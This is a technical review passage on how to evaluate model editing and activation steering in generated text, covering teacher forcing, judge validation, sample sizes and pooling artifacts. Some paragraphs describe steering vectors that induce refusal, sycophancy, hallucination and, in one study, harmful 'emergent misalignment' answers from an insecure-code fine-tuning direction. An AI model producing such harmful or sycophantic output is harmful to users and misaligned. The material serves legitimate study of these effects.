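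The tokens within an answer also depend on one another. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, point out that after "Massachusetts" a model is likely to continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. Under teacher forcing, a model can therefore predict the later tokens of an answer correctly even when it doesn't know the answer. They tested an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 2,000 factual questions and used a judge model to compare its own responses with the reference answers. The two disagreed on 67% of the questions. On these, the teacher-forced token accuracy was still 37.6%, hardly lower than the 40.6% on questions where they agreed.

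Teacher forcing and free generation can give different scores once the model gets a token wrong. Suppose the model gets only the second token of a five-token answer wrong under teacher forcing. The experimenter replaces it with the correct token, the model gets the next three right, and the score is 80%. If the model writes the answer itself, it continues from its own wrong token and may get the rest wrong too, for a score of 20%. Both tests give the model the same text up to the first error, so under greedy decoding they give the same result for whether the whole answer is correct, but they can give a wrong answer different amounts of partial credit.

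### Knowledge edits under a realistic test

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such differences matter for weight edits that change a model's answer to a factual question. It tested six editing methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning. MEND trains a second network to predict the weight change, but it did not work with the architecture of Llama-3-8b. ROME and MEMIT locate the layers that matter for a fact and edit those. GRACE and WISE store the new fact in added parameters and leave the original weights unchanged.

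Yang and colleagues used two established editing benchmarks and built a third, QAEdit, from 19,249 questions in three widely used question-answering datasets. One question is who Grete Stern was married to, and the target answer is Horacio Coppola. For each model, they used only the questions it had answered wrongly before editing, which left between 10,213 and 12,715. Each edit started from the original model, so no edit could interfere with another.

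Success on QAEdit averaged about 96% under the usual evaluation, but a realistic question-answering test of the same edits found an average of 38.9% over all models and 38.5% for Llama-2-7b-chat. The average also fell from about 96% to 43.8% and 55.7% on the two established benchmarks, so QAEdit's harder questions are not the main reason for the drop. The usual evaluation also hid large differences between methods. On Llama-3-8b, ROME and GRACE both scored at least 98.7% on QAEdit under the usual evaluation, but in the realistic test ROME scored 69.1% and GRACE 1.8%.

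The two evaluations differ in four ways. The usual one poses the question alone, uses teacher forcing, cuts the output to the length of the reference answer, and scores the share of matching tokens. The realistic one puts a task instruction before the question, lets the model generate its own tokens, ends the answer at a natural stop such as a full stop, a line break or the end-of-text marker, and uses GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the answer is right. Yang and colleagues varied these settings one at a time on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 questions. Their results can be arranged in rows, each keeping the changes from the rows above it.

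| Condition | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual evaluation | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Add a task instruction | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| Replace teacher forcing with autoregressive generation | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| Replace token matching with a judge | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Replace the fixed length with a natural stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

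With the instruction, most methods score 6 to 7 points lower, and GRACE scores almost 59 points lower. Yang and colleagues attribute GRACE's large drop to weak generalisation, meaning that the edit hardly works when the text around the question changes. Task instructions usually improve the unedited Llama-3-8b's performance, so the instruction itself is unlikely to be the problem.

Autoregressive generation lowers the scores by another 8 to 38 points. GRACE has the largest drop, from 41.2% of tokens matched under teacher forcing to 3.6% when the model writes the answer itself. The teacher-forced score is close to the 37.6% that Liu and colleagues found for facts their model didn't know. The comparison is rough because they used other questions and an instruction-tuned version of the model, but a teacher-forced score of about 40% may reflect no knowledge of the new fact.

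Scoring with the judge lowers the result by a further 3 to 11 points, because token matching gives credit for partly correct names. Exact matching would avoid this but can be far too strict. For example, it rejects "MIT" when the reference answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". In the test by Liu and colleagues, every token of the reference answer ranked first for only 0.5% of the questions on which the model's response agreed with that answer.

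Of these changes, the natural stop has the largest effect for FT-M, ROME, MEMIT and WISE. Averaged over the five methods, letting the answer run to a natural stop lowers the score by 20 points with the task instruction and 61 without it. Replacing teacher forcing lowers it by 19 points with the instruction and 4 without. Because each effect depends on the other settings, the decline can't be split into fixed shares for each cause. Compounding token errors alone could not explain the decline, because the answers are short. At 96% accuracy per token, a four-token answer would still be fully right 85% of the time.

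### A right answer that the model then spoils

The stopping rule matters because an edited model often gives the right answer and then keeps writing. Yang and colleagues describe three forms of this. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, a model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Another answer gave the target name, Mary Kom, and then discussed her boxing career, which was irrelevant to the question. A third began with the correct "April 1st" but then claimed that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. All three get perfect scores if the evaluator cuts each output at the length of the reference answer.

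The usual training objective for an edit makes this failure likely, because it raises the probability of the answer's tokens after the question but may not cover what follows them. Once the answer is in the text, the edited weights still favour it, which could explain the repetitions. The instruction helps models stop. When output ran until the model stopped on its own, FT-M's success was 52.8% with the instruction and 20.2% without it. Whether some of these outputs count as failures is a matter of judgement, since a lenient reader would accept a correct name written three times.

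All of these results concern one edit at a time. Yang and colleagues also applied 1,000 edits in sequence to the same model. After these edits, FT-M succeeded on 40.5% of the edited questions in the realistic test, and the other methods averaged 9.3%. Accuracy on unrelated questions averaged only 21.3%, which means much of the damage was general. The result of testing a single edit may therefore not hold for a model that has received hundreds.

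### Autoregressive tests in later editing research

In later work, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) report both kinds of score. Their paper, *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, describes applying edits one after another to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then testing the models at the end. To preserve the model's ordinary writing, their method, GLIME, also trains on pairs of better and worse responses to unrelated prompts. The table compares GLIME with an earlier method, AlphaEdit, on 1,000 facts from the MQuAKE dataset.

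| Model and method | Teacher forcing | Autoregressive generation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, AlphaEdit | 91.2% | 60.4% |
| Llama, GLIME | 93.7% | 83.0% |
| Qwen, AlphaEdit | 98.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen, GLIME | 95.8% | 77.2% |

On Qwen, AlphaEdit scores slightly higher than GLIME under teacher forcing, but GLIME succeeds almost four times as often in generated answers. A researcher who chose between them by the teacher-forced score would have picked the method that does worse in generated text.

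Scores aren't always lower when the model writes its own text. On reworded questions, GLIME scored 71.6% on Qwen under teacher forcing and 81.2% when the model wrote its own answer. This gap may partly reflect the scoring rule as well as the effect of the model's own text. The generative test checks whether the response contains the answer string, so a response can pass even if it has words before or after the answer that would lower a token-by-token score.

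GLIME also includes a case where a multiple-choice test misses an effect that appears in generated text. When Jung and colleagues left out the training on response pairs, Llama still wrote the edited fact correctly 82.6% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the full method. But its score on four-option questions about the same facts fell from 63.3% to 1.4%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model may have consistently picked other options or stopped following the format.

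To measure side effects on unrelated facts, Liu and colleagues compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after the edit. They do this at the last token of the question, where no answer token can yet influence the result. This is more sensitive than checking whether a reference answer still scores highest, and it doesn't favor familiar phrases. But it measures only the direct effect at one step, so it can't detect when an edited model starts answering an unrelated question correctly and then becomes incoherent.

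### Recovery while steering continues

In the editing examples, the text gets worse as it goes on, but generated text can also help a model return to the user's question. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave five models 38 everyday requests, such as how to calculate a probability or fold a fitted sheet, and steered them towards an unrelated topic at every generated token. The steering directions came from sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break activations down into many features, each with its own direction. For each feature, they chose a steering strength at which the model's first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100.

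In one response, Llama-3.3-70B was supposed to explain probability while being steered towards body positions. It generated text about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. A judge scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75, although the second still included a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

Llama-3.3-70B made at least one such restart in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and in 3.8% of the 4,877 its last attempt was better than its first. The four smaller models stayed below 1%. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 responses. The result doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders, since directions computed from Wikipedia article titles gave a rate of 3.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0% to 6.5%. The 70B model differs from the others in more than size, so the comparison can't establish that its size explains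 the recovery.

Recovery was most common at intermediate doses. In a sweep over ten doses, the rate of successful restarts peaked at 1.0%, at a dose slightly below the one that brought first attempts down to 30. This makes sense because a low dose leaves little to correct and a high one turns the text into repetition. The curve is rough, though, because each dose had only about 226 responses, so 1.0% is two or three of them. The peak is lower than the 3.8% in the main experiment because the sweep used the same dose for all features, which was too strong for some and too weak for others.

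McKenzie and colleagues used prefilling to find out how much of the recovery comes from the text. In the first control, they gave the model the opening 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic responses and let it continue without steering. This corresponds to the cell of the earlier table with steering off and text from the steered run.

| | Responses with a restart | Restarts that improved the answer |
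|---|---|---|
| Steering off, off-topic opening supplied | 7.0% to 13.5% | about 95% |
| Steering on throughout, same requests | 2% to 3% | about 50% |

The off-topic text alone is therefore enough to trigger a restart, so the model doesn't need to detect the steering vector itself. Continued steering makes restarts rarer and less successful. Most of the unsteered continuations contained no restart either, but the judge counted only explicit phrases such as "wait, that's not right", so some of them may have returned to the question without one.

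The second control tested whether the model stays on topic after a restart, with steering still on, simply because it now has relevant text to continue from. For each of 447 successful recoveries, McKenzie and colleagues supplied a relevant opening, written without steering and equal in length to the text after the restart, and let the model continue under steering. A judge scored only the continuation for relevance. The average score was 8.7 with no opening and 30.4 with the supplied one, compared with 54.5 for the model's own text after a restart.

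Relevant text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the wording of the correction may be especially effective as context, or that the act of correcting may engage some further mechanism in the model. Selection may also explain some of the remaining difference. The 447 responses were included because their second attempts had gone well, whereas the continuations from supplied openings included both good and bad ones.

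Successful restarts occurred in only 3.8% of responses, too few to change an average over thousands of responses much, but this rate depends on the prompt. When McKenzie and colleagues added an instruction to stop and get back on track after any digression, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of responses and successful restarts rose to 14.8%. One extra sentence in the prompt can therefore make the effect of the same vector at the same dose less lasting, while the score for the first attempt stays about the same.

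### A brief push at the start

If the generated text carries much of the effect, a researcher may not need to steer every token. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested this with "prefix steering", which steers the model for one or five tokens, starting at the last token of the prompt, and then lets it continue without intervention. They compared this with steering throughout the response in two Qwen3 models and two OLMo 3 models, ranging from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

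Three of the five tasks concerned refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment and politeness. The other two required the final line of a solution to a mathematics problem to give the answer either in a box or in plain text. For each method, Zhu and Zhu used 50 examples to choose the layer and dose that had the strongest effect while keeping at least 80% of the model's score on a test of general ability.

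Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of full steering and usually did less harm to general ability. In one example, the researchers steered only the last prompt token, and the model began its response with "Sorry" and went on to refuse. The results on mathematics tasks are more surprising because the target behaviour comes at the end of the response. Early steering still influenced the format of the last line after the model had worked through the problem, in responses of up to 4,096 tokens. Full steering had a stronger effect in some settings, so the main advantage of brief steering is a better balance between effect and damage.

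A harder push can partly make up for a shorter one. Zhu and Zhu analysed this for a single attention head with everything else held fixed. Suppose full steering adds the vector with dose $\lambda$ at every position in a set $S$, and the head gives position $i$ the attention weight $w_i$. The dose at a single position $j$ that best imitates this is approximately

$$\beta^{*} = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} w_i}{w_j}$$

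With five equally weighted positions, the single push has to be five times as strong. If position $j$ already receives half of the group's attention, it only has to be twice as strong. The match is exact if the push doesn't change the attention weights. In a comparison with steering at 128 positions in OLMo 3 7B, $\beta^{*}$ gave the smallest average error in the head's output among the doses tested. It isn't necessarily the best dose for behaviour, because repeated pushes also change later activations, and an exact imitation of full steering would probably also reproduce its damage.

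The comparison between brief and full steering may be slightly unfair to full steering, because Zhu and Zhu tried only four relative doses (0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10). Results on dose in other models suggest that the best dose for steering every token could lie between 0.1 and 1, where this search would have missed it. But the wide spacing between doses can't fully explain the results, because they found the same general pattern with a second method, which rotates the activation to a chosen angle and which they tested in finer steps.

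A brief intervention can affect later tokens by two routes. It changes the stored activations at the first few positions, which later tokens attend to, and it changes the early text. If the model has written "Sorry", that word alone may be enough for it to continue with a refusal. The stored activations seem a more natural explanation for an effect on the final line of a long solution. The format vectors came from the last token of prompts with and without a formatting instruction, so adding one may have much the same effect as including the instruction. Zhu and Zhu say that their behavioural experiments do not separate the two routes.

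Prefilling could separate effects carried by the generated text from effects carried by stored activations. The researcher would steer the model once, let it write twenty tokens, and give those tokens to the unsteered model, which would compute all its activations from scratch. If the behaviour continues, the text is enough to carry it. For the opposite test, the researcher would keep the altered activations at the last prompt token but supply the first twenty tokens from an unsteered response. Any effect that remains must come through the stored activations. Shih and colleagues' state edits suggest that the two routes can also work in succession, because an internal change altered the next state the model wrote, and the model then continued from that state.

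### When to steer and how long to watch

Brief steering probably works best when the model has several reasonable ways to begin and will continue with the one it starts. It may fail when something in the context keeps working against it, as the user's question did against the off-topic steering in the experiment by McKenzie and colleagues. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, studied a similar conflict, in which steering had to counteract a system prompt that told the model to be dishonest or dismissive. That prompt remains in the context for the whole conversation, which is a reason to keep steering available throughout.

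Steering every token has its own cost. In conversations of five or ten turns, Herbster and colleagues found that it caused a lot of repetition, both within a turn and from one turn to the next. They compared it with two methods that check each token first. With $\rho$ for the activation's component along the steering direction (a unit vector $\hat v$), $m$ for a threshold and $s$ for a target value, one of them applies

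$$h \leftarrow h + (s-\rho)\,\hat v \quad \text{only if } \rho < m$$

and leaves all other tokens alone. Both selective methods maintained the desired behaviour with much less repetition. The repetition would hardly show in a test of single answers, because much of it consists of sentences from earlier turns.

Side effects within a single response can be subtler. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered three models at every generated token and had a judge compare the texts on 15 features, including formality, use of evidence and contradiction. Of 495 comparisons across models, datasets and features, 86% showed a statistically significant change, and steered texts were generally more ambiguous and contradictory. Even small changes can be statistically significant in large samples. But the researchers had chosen the steering layer by its effect on the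 answer margin, which doesn't measure any of these features.

A study of generated text should therefore treat the timing of the intervention as an experimental condition, like the layer and the dose. It can at least compare steering only the last prompt token with steering every token, each at its own best dose. If only steering every token works, the behaviour depends on continued intervention, and a fixed-prompt result is a poor guide to long responses. The one-token condition also intervenes at the same position as a fixed-prompt test that steers only the last prompt token.

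How much of a response researchers need to observe depends on the claim. For a claim about factual answers, the model has to continue to a natural stop, since Yang and colleagues found many errors just after the correct words. For a claim that a behaviour lasts, researchers should score the beginning and end of each response separately, because a single average can hide a recovery halfway through. If the behaviour comes at the end, like the final line of a solution, the response has to be long enough to reach it. Some responses will hit the token limit before they finish. It is best to report how many do and score them separately, because a response cut off during a digression might have returned to the topic in the next sentence.

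## Sampling and scoring generated responses

The generative effect is a difference between averages over many responses. The intervention can cause that difference, but so can chance, errors by the judge, and changes in which responses the researcher counts. Most of these problems are easier to prevent before generating responses than to correct afterwards.

### Prompts, arms and decoding

The prompts should be ordinary requests without answer options, held out in the same way as the questions in a fixed-prompt test. Gao and colleagues used the open questions released with the original CAA work. It helps to run the unsteered model on the candidate prompts first, because if it already refuses every request, steering towards refusal can't raise the refusal rate.

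The model then responds to every prompt under each condition, or arm: without steering, with the vector at each dose, and with random vectors of the same norm at the same doses. Gao and colleagues and Raj both compared negative, zero and positive doses in their tests on generated text, but neither included an arm with random vectors, so a rise in hallucination, for example, could come partly from general damage to the model.

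A stricter control is a vector made in the same way from harmless material. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. Emergent misalignment is when training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it behave harmfully in unrelated areas too. The researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure code and used the average change in its activations as a steering vector. Adding this vector to the original model produced harmful answers on many other topics. Vectors from secure fine-tuning had no comparable effect, so the result was not due to fine-tuning in general.

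The decoding settings should match the intended use. Gao and colleagues generated one response per prompt and dose with greedy decoding, as did Raj. Greedy decoding is repeatable, but measuring how often the behaviour occurs requires sampling several responses to each prompt. The temperature, which divides the logits before softmax, controls how varied the samples are. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

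The cap on response length also limits what the test can detect. Raj allowed up to 2,056 tokens per response. Gao and colleagues stopped at 100, which is usually enough to recognise a refusal but too short to show a late recovery.

Before seeing any steered text, the researcher should write the rubric and decide which dose and score will give the main result. Gao and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 10 with a description of each end. For refusal, 0 meant that the response gave substantive help, and 10 meant that it explicitly withheld that help.

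### How many responses

Suppose the behaviour appears in 2% of unsteered responses and 6% of steered ones. With $n$ responses per arm and $\bar p$ for the average of the two rates, the standard error of the difference is about

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{n}}$$

With 100 responses per arm, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 percentage points, so a difference of 4 points is only about 1.4 standard errors. With 400 per arm, it is about 2.9 standard errors. If the threshold for detection is the usual 1.96 standard errors, an experiment with 100 responses per arm would detect this effect about 30% of the time, and one with 400 would detect it a little over 80% of the time. A null result from the smaller experiment is therefore very weak evidence that the vector does nothing.

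If none of $n$ responses shows the behaviour, the data are still compatible with a true rate of up to about $3/n$, or 3% for 100 responses.

These calculations assume independent responses, but repeated responses to one prompt tend to resemble each other. Four hundred responses to 20 prompts contain less information than 400 responses to 400 prompts. If every prompt appears in both arms, the variance of the estimated effect is

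$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{1}{K}\left(\sigma_d^2 + \frac{s_0^2 + s_1^2}{m}\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of prompts and $m$ the number of samples per prompt in each arm. The standard deviation of the true effect from prompt to prompt is $\sigma_d$, while $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the standard deviations of repeated samples from one prompt without and with steering. More samples shrink only the second term. The table sets all three standard deviations to 2 points on a ten-point scale.

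| Prompts | Samples per prompt and arm | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 48 | 0.71 |
| 24 | 10 | 480 | 0.45 |
| 96 | 1 | 192 | 0.35 |
| 96 | 3 | 576 | 0.26 |

Sampling one response to each of 96 prompts gives a more precise estimate than sampling ten responses to each of 24 prompts, and it takes less than half as many responses. Researchers who can write more prompts should usually do that before sampling more responses per prompt.

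The confidence interval also has to account for the grouping of responses by prompt, just as Gao and colleagues resampled whole families of questions in their fixed-prompt test. A bootstrap by prompt draws $K$ prompts at random with replacement, takes all the responses to each from both arms, and recomputes the effect. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

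Raj's study has such clusters, even though each model wrote only one response per prompt and dose, because four models answered the same 24 prompts for each behaviour. This gives 96 responses per behaviour and dose but only 24 different requests. When pooling results across models, Raj therefore resampled prompts, keeping all four models' responses to each prompt together.

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) sampled responses at a temperature of 1. They combined 20 questions with ten system prompts, which gave 200 responses per trait, and averaged the results over five runs. Averaging reduces the noise from sampling, but a different set of 20 questions could still give a different result.

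### Checking the judge against people

Gao and colleagues provide a good example of how to validate a judge. They collected 918 responses from 153 prompts, two models and three doses. Three judge models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) each scored every response with the same rubric, and the researchers used the median score in their analysis. Taking the median limits the influence of a single erratic score, but it doesn't correct a mistake that all three judges make.

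Two volunteers then scored 180 of the responses, ten for each combination of model, behaviour and dose. They saw the responses in different random orders, without the model's name, the dose or the judges' scores. On 17 responses their scores differed by three points or more, and a third person, who was one of the study's authors but also blind to the conditions, settled these. For all other responses, the human score was the average of the two volunteers' scores.

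Several statistics measure agreement. The ordinary correlation shows whether high scores from one rater go with high scores from the other. It ignores a constant difference, so a judge that scored everything two points too high would still have a correlation of 1. Quadratic-weighted kappa does count such a difference. It is

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared difference between the two scores for each response}}{\text{mean squared difference after pairing the scores at random}}$$

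which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 3, the judge that is always two points too high gets a kappa of 0.82.

| Comparison | Correlation | Rank correlation | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | 0.930 | 0.896 | 82.2% | 0.920 |
| Judges and human score | 0.927 | 0.826 | 81.7% | 0.929 |
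| Hallucination only | 0.962 | 0.966 | 78.3% | 0.964 |
| Refusal only | 0.881 | 0.649 | 85.0% | 0.863 |
| Sycophancy only | 0.943 | 0.756 | 81.7% | 0.934 |

The last three rows break down the comparison between the judges and the human score. Overall, the judges agreed with the human score about as closely as the two annotators agreed with each other. Refusal has the lowest rank correlation, although 85% of its scores were within one point. One likely reason is that most refusal scores lay close together, so small disagreements could change their order. These judges are therefore less reliable for ranking responses by degree of refusal than for separating refusals from helpful answers.

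The generative effect is a difference between arms, so that difference needs checking as well as the single scores. Gao and colleagues computed the effect of each nonzero dose from the human scores and from the judges' scores. The 12 resulting pairs of effects had a correlation of 0.887, and the two effects had the same sign in 10 pairs. Each effect came from only ten prompts, so small effects could easily change sign by chance. Still, a correlation of 0.927 between single scores does not guarantee the right sign for every effect.

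Judge errors also affect the number of responses needed. In the earlier example with true rates of 2% and 6%, suppose the judge recognises 90% of the responses that show the behaviour and wrongly flags 3% of the others. The measured rates are then 4.7% and 8.2%. The difference shrinks from 4 points to 3.5, and with 400 responses per arm it is 2.0 standard errors instead of 2.9. Getting back to 2.9 would take about 830 responses per arm.

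A judge's mistakes do more harm if they differ between steered and ordinary text. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of ordinary responses but 8% of confused ones, a vector that only confuses the model could appear to increase the behaviour by up to 5 percentage points. The sample that humans score therefore has to include responses from every dose, as it did in Gao and colleagues' study. Raj hid the model and the dose from the judge, which prevents bias from knowing the condition. However, Raj did not compare the judge's scores with human ones, and lists this as a limitation.

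### How much the wording of the rubric can matter

Some labels depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They took correct solutions, replaced one step with a wrong one, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The model could ignore the wrong step and still get the right answer, explicitly correct the step, or follow it to a wrong answer.

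Jia and Mu tried four versions of the judge's instructions on the 15,336 continuations that had not ended in a wrong answer. Depending on the version, the judge labelled between 4.0% and 89.2% of them as ignoring the wrong step. A steering effect of 10 or 20 percentage points on this label would mean little if the researcher had chosen the wording after looking at the results.

Two annotators, working blind on 500 continuations, agreed on 97.4% of them, with an unweighted kappa of 0.93. After they resolved their disagreements, their labels matched the study's original ones on only 76.0%. The annotators' agreement shows that people can apply the definition consistently, but not that the judge applied it. On the continuations used to compare the four versions of the judge's instructions, the judge matched the annotators on 84% with the best version and 63% with the original.

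There was much less ambiguity about whether a continuation followed the wrong step. The annotators agreed on every case, and the study's labels matched theirs on 96.2%. The errors were concentrated in one dataset, BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. An automatic rule had marked the answers in a sample of 35 continuations from this dataset as wrong, and the annotators overturned 40% of those labels. The rule had failed on answers that were words or option letters. In comparable samples from the two other datasets, the annotators confirmed every label. An average over all datasets can hide such errors, so researchers should report agreement for each dataset.

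### Broken text is an outcome

A steered response that consists of repeated fragments counts as a failure and stays in the sample. Cao and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini to rate each response to a harmful request for harm and for coherence. Their main rate is the share of all prompts, including those with broken responses, that produce a harmful response with a coherence score above 50 out of 100.

In one experiment with 313 requests to Qwen3.5-27B, this rate was 0.3% at a steering strength of 1, 37.4% at 2.5, 12.8% at 3 and zero at 5. Average coherence fell from 94 at strength 1 to 4 at strength 5, where only 4 of the 313 responses passed the coherence threshold, so the zero is not evidence of a return to safe behaviour.

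A researcher could also divide by the number of coherent responses alone. To compare the two rates, suppose that all 313 responses passed the threshold at strength 1 but only 63 did at strength 3. The other figures below follow from Cao and colleagues' results.

| Strength | Coherent responses | Harmful and coherent | Share of all 313 | Share of coherent responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 (assumed) | 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
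| 3 | 63 (assumed) | 40 | 12.8% | 63% |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Usable harmful answers made up a much smaller share of all responses at strength 3 than at strength 2.5. However, most of the coherent responses at strength 3 were harmful, and this would be true for any number of coherent responses below 80. The share of all responses is the right measure of how often a user would receive a usable harmful answer, while the share of coherent responses describes what the model writes when it still writes sensibly.

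The harmful share of coherent responses is harder to interpret as an effect, because steering also changes which responses are coherent. Suppose a model gives 20 harmful and 80 harmless answers to 100 requests, and steering makes 60 of the harmless answers incoherent but changes nothing else. The harmful share of coherent answers rises from 20% to 50%, even though no answer became harmful. Reporting all the counts at each steering strength is safer. With the assumed figure, strength 3 would give 40 harmful coherent responses, 23 harmless coherent ones and 250 incoherent ones.

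Repeating the count at thresholds of 30 and 70 shows how much the result depends on the chosen threshold. The coherence rubric should also not measure the behaviour being steered. Izawa and colleagues define coherence to include the absence of hallucinations, but hallucination is one of the six traits they steer towards, so some loss of coherence for that trait follows from the definition.

### Standard benchmarks can miss the damage

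Izawa and colleagues compared the coherence scores with three cheaper measures in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: MMLU, which Raj also used; IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions; and perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy. They used the unsteered model to compute the perplexity of the steered text.

MMLU scores changed by at most 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at doses where the generated text was incoherent. IFEval scores declined modestly, but coherence collapsed at smaller doses. In Qwen, steering towards a trait damaged coherence much more than steering away from it, although perplexity rose about equally in both directions. In Llama, perplexity roughly tracked the loss of coherence.

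These results make sense because an MMLU answer is a single choice, which gives the model little opportunity to become incoherent, and because perplexity measures how predictable a text is, and a phrase repeated fifty times is very predictable. The comparison treats the coherence judge, GPT-4.1-mini, as the standard, although Izawa and colleagues report that its scores were consistent with human ratings.

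A capability budget based on multiple-choice benchmarks, like the one Raj used to choose doses, doesn't guarantee readable text. The researcher needs to score the coherence of the generated responses at every dose and in both directions. Counting repeated phrases and responses that reach the length cap is also useful, because these counts don't depend on a judge.

### Responses that never end

Some of Raj's steered responses did not stop. The design had 288 triplets, each with a negatively steered, an unsteered and a positively steered response to the same prompt. When a response hit the cap of 2,056 tokens, Raj reran it with a cap of 4,096. If any response in a triplet still did not end, Raj removed the whole triplet before judging. This removed 12 triplets and left 276.

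All 12 lost prompts came from Llama 3.1, in only two conditions. Negative refusal steering lost 7 of 24 prompts (29%) and positive hallucination steering lost 5 of 24 (21%), so the overall loss of 4% understates the loss in these conditions.

Removing whole triplets keeps the comparison paired, but it doesn't make the remaining prompts representative. The responses are missing because the steered model generated endless text, and the prompts that trigger this may be the ones where steering has the strongest effect. The results then describe only prompts on which the model finished its response.

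The judge's scale ran from 0 to 4, so the 7 missing refusal scores could add anything from 0 to 28 points to the total. Depending on those scores, the average for Llama 3.1 alone, over all 24 prompts, could vary by 1.17 points. The average pooled over the four models, with 96 prompts, could vary by 0.29 points, which is not far below the 0.37-point drop that Raj reports for negative refusal steering.

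These are worst cases, and the true uncertainty is probably smaller, because the unfinished responses contain thousands of tokens that a judge could have scored. A better analysis would keep every prompt and score the text up to the cap. It would also report failure to stop as a separate outcome for each arm, because a response that never ends fails the user even if it begins well.

### A false effect from pooling

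When the scores are combined in the last step, the mix of prompts can produce an effect that steering didn't cause. Jia and Mu tried to steer Gemma-2-9B with a direction associated with following the wrong step, at doses from −10 to 10. They analysed the continuations separately according to whether the model had originally ignored, corrected or followed the step.

Steering changed none of the 726 continuations in which the model had ignored the wrong step, which puts an upper limit of 0.41% on the true rate of change. Where the model had followed the step, it still did so under steering more than 92% of the time. The model had corrected the step in only 66 continuations per dose, too few for a firm conclusion.

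Now suppose each group has 66 continuations, with error rates of 0%, 0% and 94% at every dose. The pooled error rate is then 31% (62 of 198) at every dose, including zero, because the inserted mistake caused the errors. A researcher who looked only at the steered arm, knowing that all the original solutions were correct, might conclude that steering had introduced errors into nearly a third of them.

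A false dose curve appears if the mix of groups also changes with the dose. Suppose that at the highest dose, half of the continuations in the two groups without errors never end and the researcher discards them. There are still 62 errors, but now among 132 continuations, so the pooled error rate has risen from 31% to 47%. No group's error rate has changed. With $w_g(a)$ for the share of group $g$ at dose $a$ and $r_g(a)$ for its error rate, the change in the pooled rate is

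$$\sum_g w_g(0)\,\big[r_g(a)-r_g(0)\big] \;+\; \sum_g \big[w_g(a)-w_g(0)\big]\,r_g(a)$$

The first sum is the change within the groups, and the second is the change due to the shifting mix of groups. In the example, the first sum is zero and the second accounts for all 16 points. Researchers can avoid the problem by computing the effect in each group and averaging these effects with the same weights at every dose.

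Pooling can also hide a real effect. When Jia and Mu steered with eight directions at once, 14 of 57 continuations that had followed the wrong step (25%) changed type at the strongest setting. If these were pooled with two equally large groups in which no continuations changed, the rate would be only 8%. The groups have to be defined by the type of each unsteered response. If the model samples its text, some responses will change type on a second run even without steering, so each group also needs a fresh unsteered run for comparison.

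## Comparing fixed-prompt scores with generated behaviour

An intervention can change both the fixed-prompt score and the generated text, only one of them, or neither. Because the two effects have different units, the comparison starts with whether each 95% confidence interval lies above zero, lies below it, or includes it. An interval that includes zero isn't always evidence of no effect. On a ten-point scale, an interval from −0.2 to 0.4 rules out any effect large enough to matter for most purposes, but one from −0.7 to 1.2 is compatible with a useful effect.

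### Three published vectors under both tests

Gao and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat with the CAA vectors that Rimsky and colleagues had published for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy. They used lettered questions, with steering coefficients of ±1, and open responses, with coefficients of ±2. In both tests they steered from the start of the model's answer onwards. Three judge models scored the open responses from 0 to 10. The table gives each effect with its 95% interval.

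| Behaviour and model | Change in answer margin | Change in judges' score |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, 13B | 3.81 (2.86 to 4.84) | 2.72 (1.66 to 3.82) |
| Hallucination, 7B | 2.82 (2.26 to 3.38) | 0.29 (−0.65 to 1.24) |
| Refusal, 13B | 3.76 (2.90 to 4.70) | 0.10 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
| Refusal, 7B | 2.80 (2.03 to 3.56) | −0.36 (−0.96 to 0.04) |
| Sycophancy, 13B | −0.66 (−1.25 to −0.08) | 0.49 (−0.04 to 1.13) |
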